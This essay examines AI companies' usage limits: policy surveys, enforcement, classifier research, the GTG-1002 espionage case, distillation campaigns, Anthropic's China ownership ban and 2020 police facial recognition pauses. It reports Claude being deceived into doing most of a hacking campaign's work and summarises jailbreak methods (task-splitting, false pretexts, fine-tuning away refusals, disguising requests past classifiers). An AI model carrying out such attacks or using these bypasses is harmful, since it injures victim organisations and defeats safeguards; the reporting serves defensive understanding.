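# Limits that AI companies set on the use of their systems: what they achieve and how competition weakens them

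## What a usage limit is, and what would make it governance

AI companies forbid some uses of their systems, including some legal ones. For example, the *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prohibits using them to track people without their consent, whether live or through previously collected data. The banned uses include facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations. Police in much of the United States may lawfully use facial recognition, and no law required Anthropic to refuse them. A bank may still use Claude to screen its account holders for fraud if they have agreed to it.

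Rules like this one matter because a small number of companies supply the most capable models, and police forces, armies and intelligence services now want to use them. A company's refusal can hinder what a government wants to do. But it may have no effect if the company later drops the rule, cannot tell when a customer breaks it, or loses the customer to a competitor that allows the use.

A usage limit is a rule set by the company that makes or hosts an AI system. It either forbids a use or a class of user that the law would allow, or goes further than the law in enforcing a ban. Attacking other people's computers with malware, for example, is a crime in most countries, but few laws require an AI company to watch its customers for signs of it, so a company that does so has set a usage limit. Most usage limits appear in an acceptable use policy, the contract document that lists what customers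 may not do with a system.

Principled restraint means keeping a usage limit for a stated moral or safety reason when dropping it would be profitable. Anthropic forbids customers to train other AI models on Claude's outputs without its permission, but this usage limit is not principled restraint because it protects Anthropic's business. A company that bans a use no customer has asked for may be sincere, but it has not given anything up so far.

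Usage limits differ from promises about development, which concern what the company itself builds. An AI company may promise to pause the training of a model if tests show that the model is too dangerous, or to have certain safeguards ready before it goes further. Anthropic (2026) lists among its voluntary commitments a document of this sort, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. A usage limit concerns what customers do with the product, and they may object, leave or break the rule. A company could abandon a promise to pause and keep its whole usage policy, or the reverse. Restricted release, in which a company gives a model or its most dangerous abilities only to vetted users, is a borderline case, but it counts as a usage limit because the company has already built the model and is choosing who may use it.

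### What the policies contain

The fullest count of these rules is more than two years old. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) identified 127 distinct prohibitions in the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. (Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.) Anthropic had the most prohibitions, with 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each covered by 26 policies, while 21 covered child sexual abuse material. Klyman interprets this ranking as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Only 7 developers explicitly prohibited weapons, and only 7 surveillance.

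Some of the 127 are not usage limits, because a company that only restates a legal duty has not set a limit of its own. More than 40 concern content that may be illegal anyway, such as fraud or defamation. Baidu and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, forbade users to generate content that subverts state power, and took that wording from Chinese safety requirements for generative AI.

Other clauses have little to do with harm. Of the 30 developers, 6 forbade customers to train models on their models' outputs, another 16 forbade them to build a competing service, and 8 had no such clause. In July 2024, by contrast, Meta let users of its Llama 3.1 model train other models on its outputs. Klyman suggests it may have done this to gain market share. Acceptable use policies therefore serve partly commercial purposes, and the stated reason for each clause needs checking separately.

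The number of prohibitions is a poor guide to how strict a company is. Klyman found that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's oversight, had more prohibitions on average than other developers (24.5 against 20). He suggests, among other explanations, that a company loses little by writing down a ban it cannot enforce. Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, sorted the same data by type of harm and found nearly the opposite. Closed developers had more rules in most categories, though open ones had about twice as many on high-risk applications, which include threats to national security. The results may differ because of how the researchers in each study classified developers as open or closed.

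### How a company enforces a limit

Companies can enforce a limit in five ways. Contract terms let a company end service or go to court if a customer breaches them. The company can also train the model to refuse. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further on chosen examples) to decline direct requests for illicit advice. It can add a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks forbidden ones, regardless of how the model would respond. It can monitor accounts over time and warn, slow down, suspend or ban customers it suspects of violations. Finally, it can control who gets access by country, by type of customer or by vetting. Anthropic uses all five, and it combines vetting with classifiers by letting security researchers and life scientists apply for accounts with looser automatic blocks.

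None of these works every time, even on the company's own computers. Klyman cites experiments in which researchers got past the safety measures by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority. Other researchers used the companies' fine-tuning services to train the refusals out of a model.

A developer loses much more control when the model runs on the customer's machines. It can no longer monitor use, and the customer can choose not to run its classifiers. Trained refusals remain in the model, but a customer who has the parameters can privately remove them by fine-tuning. The developer can control access only by deciding whether to hand over the model. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, supplied parameters to customers on their own premises, so it at least chose its customers. A company that posts an open-weight model for anyone to download no longer chooses who gets it.

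The contract still applies to open-weight models, but only weakly. Open-weight licences are a type of copyright licence, and according to Klyman it is unclear whether machine-learning models can be copyrighted. Licensees may also have no duty to enforce the terms against people they pass the model to. Klyman still expects businesses to comply because they dislike legal risk, and he points out that most users don't want to produce forbidden material. Licences are least effective against the people their drafters worry about most. Neumann and Jones proposed a partial fix, in which filter programs would ship with an open model and a licence check would stop the model from running if the user failed to keep the filters up to date. That might work on careless users, but a determined user who has the parameters on disk could presumably run the model without the filters.

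Resale through cloud companies falls between the two settings. Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven of the developers in Klyman's sample, including Amazon itself, and their rules differed considerably. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had used the available tools to enforce each developer's policy.

### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

Companies publish their rules but say much less about how they enforce them. Klyman reported in 2024 that, in the transparency reports of 14 developers, 10 disclosed some general details of enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons when they acted. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman argued that without more information, outsiders could not tell whether companies were applying these policies, and that a company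 could easily publish one as public relations.

Companies still disclosed little a year later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public, including five yes-or-no tests on acceptable use policies. The tests cover whether a company discloses which users it allows, which uses it allows, how it enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region. All 13 companies disclosed the permitted users and uses. Only Anthropic passed all five tests. Six companies (OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Midjourney) passed three, so none of them can have passed both enforcement tests. Meta passed only the tests on permitted users and uses, so it passed neither enforcement test. The average overall score also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, but more than half of the 100 tests were new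 and the set of companies had changed, so the fall does not reliably show that companies became more secretive.

Even a perfect score on those five tests leaves much hidden. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The total also includes bans for breaking its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic does not break the total down by rule, so the figure doesn't show how many accounts, if any, it closed for surveillance.

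The law now requires some disclosure. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires Anthropic to report on content moderation for certain features of its Claude.ai site, which it does in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to the firms that build on their models. As Klyman notes, the Act does not require developers to enforce those policies.

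### Five questions for every case

The cases differ in almost everything, from the product to the customer to the reason given, so it helps to ask the same things of each:

- Who wrote the rule, and who can change it?
- Who can see a breach?
- What follows a breach?
- Can a refused user go elsewhere?
- What does the limit cost the company?

Anthropic's surveillance rule is typical in that the company wrote it and can rewrite it. Anthropic reviews its policy every year, according to La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026), and it published the current version on 8 October 2026, five weeks before it took effect. Some rules became more explicit. The ban on weapons work now mentions guidance software and the arming of drones because, Anthropic said, people had tried to use its models for such things. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude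 AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reported that the company also loosened a rule by removing its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, which it had kept in August 2025 when it relaxed other rules on political content. Both changes may be sensible, but Anthropic alone decided to make them. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers where it judges the safeguards adequate, so the published text may not be the one that binds an agency.

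If a police force used Claude to follow someone, Anthropic might notice, but the person being followed almost certainly would not, and no outside body is responsible for checking. Anthropic would decide how to respond. It says that it "may" warn a customer or limit or end the customer's access, but it does not commit to any of these.

Displacement happens when a refused customer gets the same capability from another supplier. If displacement is complete, the limit changes little except who gets paid. Often it will be partial because the substitute is worse, more expensive or slower to arrive, and the limit then causes some delay or difficulty. Klyman's count suggests that there was plenty of room for displacement in 2024, when 23 of the 30 developers had no explicit rule on surveillance. The count probably overstates that room, since some of the 23 made only models that generate images, video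 or sound, and a company with no written rule can still turn a customer away.

Keeping a rule may lose a company a contract, take up staff time, or anger a government. These consequences matter partly because a company that accepts them gives outsiders a better reason to believe in its motives than any statement could. Rules also burden users, and companies do not always take this into account. Klyman's examples include social services that give safety advice to people who use drugs, and robotics firms that might have breached a clause on heavy machinery in Meta's licence for Llama 2.

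Displacement and cost affect whether a limit has any effect and how long it is likely to last. Authorship, visibility and consequences affect whether it deserves to be called governance, which at a minimum means constraining conduct in a way that other people can rely on. If a company can rewrite its rule whenever it likes, nobody else can see a breach, and nothing in particular has to follow from one, the rule may still be an accurate description of what the company does today. But outsiders cannot distinguish it from a business decision that the company could reverse tomorrow. The people it should protect cannot tell whether it is in force and have no standing to object if it lapses.

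An AI company can do fairly well on these points with its own customers, because it sets the rules, watches for breaches and closes the accounts of users who break them. But nobody oversees the company in the same way. Klyman describes this as a problem of legitimacy, since no democratic process chose technology companies to decide which uses of a general-purpose technology are acceptable.

Defenders of company limits can reply that private standards have long governed other industries. Underwriters Laboratories, a private American testing body, has certified electrical goods since the 1890s. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks set data-security rules for shops that take cards, require outside assessments of the larger ones, and fine those that fail to comply. Private rules can also change faster than legislation, as Anthropic's additions on drones and guidance software suggest. Klyman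 himself describes acceptable use policies as an early form of self-regulation with a significant effect on the market.

This reply is right that a rule does not need a legislature behind it, but it applies less well to a rule that one company writes, monitors and enforces alone. A toaster manufacturer could not amend the Underwriters Laboratories standard by itself, and a shop could not be the sole judge of its own card security. In both cases, an outside party checked compliance and could withhold the certificate or impose the charge. An AI company could move toward that arrangement by opening its enforcement records to an outside auditor. It could also write a limit into a signed contract, which neither party can alter alone, although the public may then never see the terms.

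## Enforcing limits on paying customers: Anthropic's action against hackers and Chinese-owned firms

A hacking case shows how much control an AI company has over customers who use its models on the company's servers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It later concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it called GTG-1002, was using the tool to break into companies and government agencies.

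### How Anthropic caught GTG-1002

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's human operators chose the targets and built software that passed the work to Claude Code in small pieces. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic said that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

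Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round the refusals by lying about who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked legitimate by itself. But their activity went on long enough to trigger detection. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as they identified them. Anthropic also notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for hacking and began to develop a system for spotting autonomous attacks earlier.

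The bans cut the group off from the accounts that Anthropic had found, but they did not undo the breaches it had already made. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to the breached systems to other teams for longer operations, and closing a Claude account does not remove that access. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results because these sometimes included passwords that did not work.

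Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this. It did not publish the start date of the campaign, the number of accounts or the names of the victims, and its report contained no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own systems. There are good reasons to protect victims, but outsiders could check very little. In the first version of the shorter account, Anthropic said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. It corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

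The case did not deter others. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including people working alone. One operation, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attackers had Claude rewrite their malware whenever security products recognised it.

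In another of the 2026 cases, criminals stole a company's API key (a code that lets software use an account) and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Vetting new customers would not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer. Free, publicly available software now reproduces much of the system GTG-1002 had to build, so a banned attacker can presumably rebuild the operation around another company's model.

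Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It restricts their hacking abilities more heavily, partly by vetting users. The stronger safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have been content with cheaper models, or Anthropic may have missed some attackers.

### How classifiers work, and how well

A company with millions of users cannot have people read every conversation, so it uses classifiers to sort them first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the classifiers Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

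The researchers begin with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that has not learned to refuse then generates example requests and answers for both lists. The researchers translate, reword and disguise these examples to imitate the tricks users try, then use them to train smaller models to tell permitted subjects from forbidden ones.

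One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, and estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering 405 people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 of them took an active part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product.

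The researchers then built a more usable version and tested it on chemical-weapons questions with automated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and they increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so chemists and students are refused more often than the average suggests. The usable version faced only automated attacks, so the paper's strongest evidence of security comes from the earlier system, which was too strict to use.

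Human testers later found 13 serious vulnerabilities in a version of the two-classifier design, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Four of these were universal jailbreaks at the half-detail standard, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The design judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could disguise each to look harmless on its own.

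The new system judges the answer together with the request. This costs more, so the researchers put a cheap check in front of it. The cheap check is a linear probe, a small calculation on the main model's internal activity, which costs almost nothing because the model has already produced that activity. It monitors everything and passes the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The final decision combines both scores. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

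| Design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the old classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe first, larger classifier if needed | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

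The clearest gain is in cost. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 test, the new ones would add less than 1%. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first looks, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, while their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

The security gain is plausible but uncertain. Testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreaks in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. At the old system's rate, they would have found between three and four serious vulnerabilities in that many attempts. But if such discoveries happen at random, they would find one or none about 12% of the time even at that rate. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the third design in the table, though with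 considerable effort and automated tools. All the researchers work at Anthropic, although government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of the system.

Even a jailbreak that works may give the attacker worse help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two methods of disguise. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

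These results concern weapons, where the forbidden subjects are fairly easy to list. Requests about hacking are harder to classify because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals. GTG-1002 exploited this by breaking its attacks into tasks that a real security company might have set.

### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.38% of the rest, which is close to the 2025 figures. It then flags 95 harmful requests and about 3,800 harmless ones, so about 98% of the flags are false.

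In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

If *f* is lowered to 0.05%, the refusal rate of the 2026 system, there are about 500 false flags and the same 95 true ones, so 84% of the flags are still false. If only 10 of the million requests were harmful, that share would rise back to about 98%. These numbers are rough, because nobody knows how many requests are harmful and some of the refusals in the tests may have been correct.

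The harm from mistaken flags depends on how the company responds to them. If it only blocks the answer, 500 people have to rephrase a question or give up on it, which the company may accept in order to stop 95 others. If it closed every flagged account or reported the owners to the police, it would mostly punish innocent people. Several flags on one account are better evidence than one, but a toxicologist who asks similar questions every day may be wrongly flagged each time.

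This is why Anthropic needed ten days and a team of investigators for GTG-1002. It cannot do the same for all the millions of accounts it bans, and presumably closes most through automated checks with little or no human investigation.

### The ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic also refuses some customers regardless of how they would use Claude. Its terms already prohibited use in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies got access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 4 September 2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from those regions through ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A software company in Singapore would lose access if a company in Shenzhen owned 60% of it, even if all its staff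 and customers were in Singapore.

Anthropic gave two reasons, security and competition. It said Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, so their use of Claude could serve the Chinese military. Chinese companies could also train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, and then compete globally with companies from the United States and its allies.

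No law required the ban. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it as the first time a US AI company had limited sales in this way. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Blocks AI Access For Firms Linked To Chinese Communist Party*. TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions* reported him as saying that this was "a significant fraction of our revenue" at the time.

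All these figures come from Anthropic, and they may not cover exactly the same customers. The amounts are plausible. When Anthropic announced a funding round in September 2025, it said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. A loss of $200 million to $500 million would have been 4 to 10% of that.

### How customers got round the ban

Some companies used Claude through other routes. In July 2026, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relayed a Financial Times investigation, which found that Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, had given employees Claude accounts through its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Other companies went through foreign subsidiaries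 and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law.

AI developers did this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned one, the reseller replaced it.

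The individual requests were often harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests about the few abilities most useful for training a model. It then traced the campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

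The practice continued after the February report. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic sent two US senators a letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to news carried by Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. By September, ThePrint reported, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account.

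That is a poor record for a ban, although without it Chinese companies could have bought the same access openly and probably more cheaply. Ant and ByteDance broke Anthropic's terms even though they had alternatives, which suggests that the alternatives were not as good. Anthropic describes itself as the only leading AI company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are incorporated, and Chinese developers have their own models. The ban probably added some expense and delay for Ant and ByteDance, but nobody has measured how much.

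Enforcement also burdens other users. Anthropic has reportedly started checking the time zones of users' computers and demanding identity documents, including government IDs, from accounts that it finds suspicious. Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share Beijing's time zone, so a computer's time zone alone is weak evidence, and legitimate users can be wrongly flagged here too.

The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* mentioned reports of hidden code in Claude Code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese AI developer. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, called it a March 2026 experiment against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude Code. Customers anywhere might reasonably want to know what else a programming tool checks for, particularly when Anthropic's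 usage policy forbids them to track people without their consent.

### Security or rivalry

Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Claude away from Chinese AI developers, and it mentioned competition when it announced the ownership ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had publicly advocated technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek released a model that surprised the American industry. Anthropic also used its February report to argue for controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Such controls would hold back its Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese military.

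But Anthropic's security argument explains the breadth of its rule better than its commercial interest does. If it had only wanted to hold back rivals, it could have barred AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned banks, shops and factories that were never going to build a competing model. Instead it barred them all and gave up their money. That fits the security argument, because the Chinese state could put pressure on a bank as easily as on an AI developer.

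The evidence since then is less helpful, because Anthropic's published complaints relating to the ban are mainly about distillation, where its security and commercial interests coincide. Anthropic says that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against weapons and hacking, and that the danger grows if its maker releases it for anyone to download. That concern is reasonable. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. However, a competitor that wanted to discredit Chinese developers would say much the same.

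Anthropic's description of the practice is also open to a fair objection. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely use distillation on their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where to draw the line between the practice Anthropic describes and standard industry practice. The false accounts and resellers are easier to condemn than the training itself.

The ban is also an imprecise way to protect security. It excludes a Chinese-owned shoe retailer, but spies would not disclose who owns their organisation. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 within about two weeks of announcing the ban, by monitoring the accounts' activity. The ban might still keep Claude out of the ordinary work of companies that supply the Chinese military, which is closer to Anthropic's stated aim. It seems to be principled restraint towards customers who posed no competitive threat, but excluding those who did seems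 to have protected Anthropic's own business as well as security.

### What the terms allow in law

Anthropic can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms. This is by far its most useful remedy, because it requires no court order or proof of loss. The company could also sue for breach of contract and ask for damages or an injunction, a court order to stop. Fortune said Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's own statement accused them of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Those are private rules, and a court might not enforce all of them.

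Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that the restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are much weaker than they look. They observed that no model developer had tried to enforce its terms through monetary penalties or injunctions, though some accounts had been suspended. They think the developers had good reason to be cautious.

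Software companies usually control what customers do by owning a copyright and licensing it on conditions, so a customer who breaks the conditions can become liable for infringement. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright mostly does not cover a model's parameters or outputs, because US law requires a human author and a machine process produces both. If they are right, the developer may have no copyright to license.

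Anthropic can still rely on contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who finds Claude's answers on a public website and trains a model on them has made no agreement with Anthropic. Even a claim against a customer may fail because of pre-emption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides equivalent state-law claims. If Congress left some material free to copy, a company may not be able to use its terms of service to forbid copying it. In 2024 a federal court in California used similar reasoning to dismiss claims by X, the social network, against Bright Data, which had copied public posts from its site.

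Henderson and Lemley also expect limited help from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. They think courts will probably be even less willing to enforce clauses that forbid competition than clauses against harmful use. They don't think weak enforcement would be entirely bad, since broad terms can discourage honest research and protect large companies from competitors. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, though they accept that developers would have fewer tools against misuse in the meantime.

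The argument is strongest against open-weight licences and clauses on distillation. Anthropic's cases differ because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, either its own or those of cloud partners. Anthropic sells a service and can stop providing it whether or not anyone holds a copyright in Claude's answers. American businesses are generally free to choose their customers, within the limits of discrimination and competition law. Pre-emption may stop Anthropic from controlling what happens to text that has left its servers, but it would not force the company to reopen an account for a hacker or a subsidiary of ByteDance.

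Courts have also been more willing to help when the defendant used false accounts or ignored a clear refusal. In 2022 a federal court found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who set up fake profiles. In an earlier case, an appeals court held that a company called Power Ventures had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. Resellers that replace each banned Claude account with a new one look more like Power Ventures than like customers who misunderstood the terms, because Anthropic has already refused them access.

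Winning in court might still achieve little. Anthropic would have to identify the people behind thousands of false accounts, show what the breaches had cost it, and collect from companies whose main assets are in China, where courts seldom enforce American judgments. A lawsuit would be more useful against a reseller or subsidiary with assets in the United States or Singapore. Against the rest, Anthropic relies on finding and closing the accounts. It can do this only where it can monitor how customers use Claude, and it lacks the tools to do so inside classified military systems.

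## Police facial recognition: IBM, Amazon and Microsoft since 2020

In June 2020, Amazon told police to stop using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, and IBM and Microsoft made similar promises the same week. Amazon runs Rekognition on its own servers, much as Anthropic runs Claude, but says it does not look at customers' content without their agreement. The three companies' promises are more than six years old, so there is a long record of how well they lasted and what police did instead.

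Police mostly use facial recognition to find suspects. The software compares a face from surveillance footage with a database of photographs, such as mug shots, and returns possible matches for an investigator to check.

### Three promises in one week

IBM was the first of the three companies to act. On 8 June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). This applied to every customer, and IBM also stopped its research and development. But because the statement covered only "general purpose" software, IBM could still build a system for a particular client.

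Amazon followed two days later with a short statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Organisations that rescue trafficking victims or look for missing children could continue to use the software. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules.

On 11 June 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Microsoft had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Smith did not say whether the promise covered federal agencies or foreign police.

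Microsoft had refused some police business before that week. In 2019 it said it had turned down a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, although it had agreed to sell the technology to a US prison. *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement* (Boghani, 2020) gives both examples.

### Errors, protests and small revenues

By 2020 researchers had shown that some facial analysis software made far more mistakes with some groups than with others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and Microsoft's for 20.8%, while none of the three was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In a 2019 follow-up, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that Amazon's software was wrong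 for about 31% of darker-skinned women.

Amazon disputed the researchers' methods, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two photographs. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested matching with algorithms from 99 developers. In comparisons of one photograph with another, many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Amazon had not submitted its software, so the test does not show how Rekognition would have performed.

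In 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 85 other groups called on Amazon, Microsoft and Google not to sell facial recognition to government. Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal to ban such sales that May. Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, defended the sales in an interview with the programme *Frontline*. He said that the technology had helped to find missing children and trafficking victims, that Amazon had received no reports of police misuse in more than two years, and that the federal government should "hurry up" and regulate.

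The lack of reports was weak evidence, because people often do not know that police have used the software on them. Boghani describes a man facing drug charges in Florida who found out only when he questioned the detectives under oath. Jassy's other points were more reasonable, and Amazon was still making them in February 2020.

The evidence on errors changed little between February and June. But in May, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the country. These events are the most likely reason for Amazon's timing. IBM's decision apparently took longer. A person familiar with it told Reuters that IBM had made it over several months, according to The Express Tribune.

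None of the companies gave up much money. The same article cited a CNBC report that IBM's facial recognition business brought in no significant revenue, and Microsoft had no US police sales to lose. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid between $6 and $12 a month, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Hillsboro Signal's *Washington County Sheriff Office routinely uses facial recognition software to scan suspects*. Even a thousand such customers would have paid Amazon at most $144,000 a year. Amazon may have given up future growth, but in 2020 the pause probably harmed it less than the bad publicity did. The promises may have been sincere, but they are weak evidence that the companies acted on principle.

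### Who kept supplying the police

Most police forces did not need a new supplier. Many US agencies already used NEC of Japan or the European companies Idemia and Cognitec, while a smaller number used Amazon, according to *IBM quits facial recognition, joins call for police reforms* (Associated Press, via Inquirer Technology, 2020). New York's police had tested IBM's software but later used other vendors.

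Smith said that if responsible companies left the market to those "not prepared to take a stand", this would not necessarily serve the country or its Black citizens well (TRT World, *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in banning face-recognition sales to police*). He therefore argued that Congress had to act too.

Clearview AI, a New York company, was already a large alternative supplier. It collects photographs from social media and other websites, so police can search for people who have never been arrested. Early in 2020 it claimed that more than 600 law enforcement agencies used its app. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches. In September 2025 the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract for Clearview's database of more than 50 billion facial images, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's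 *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Police could therefore easily buy the technology elsewhere, though these figures don't show how many of Clearview's customers, if any, came from Amazon.

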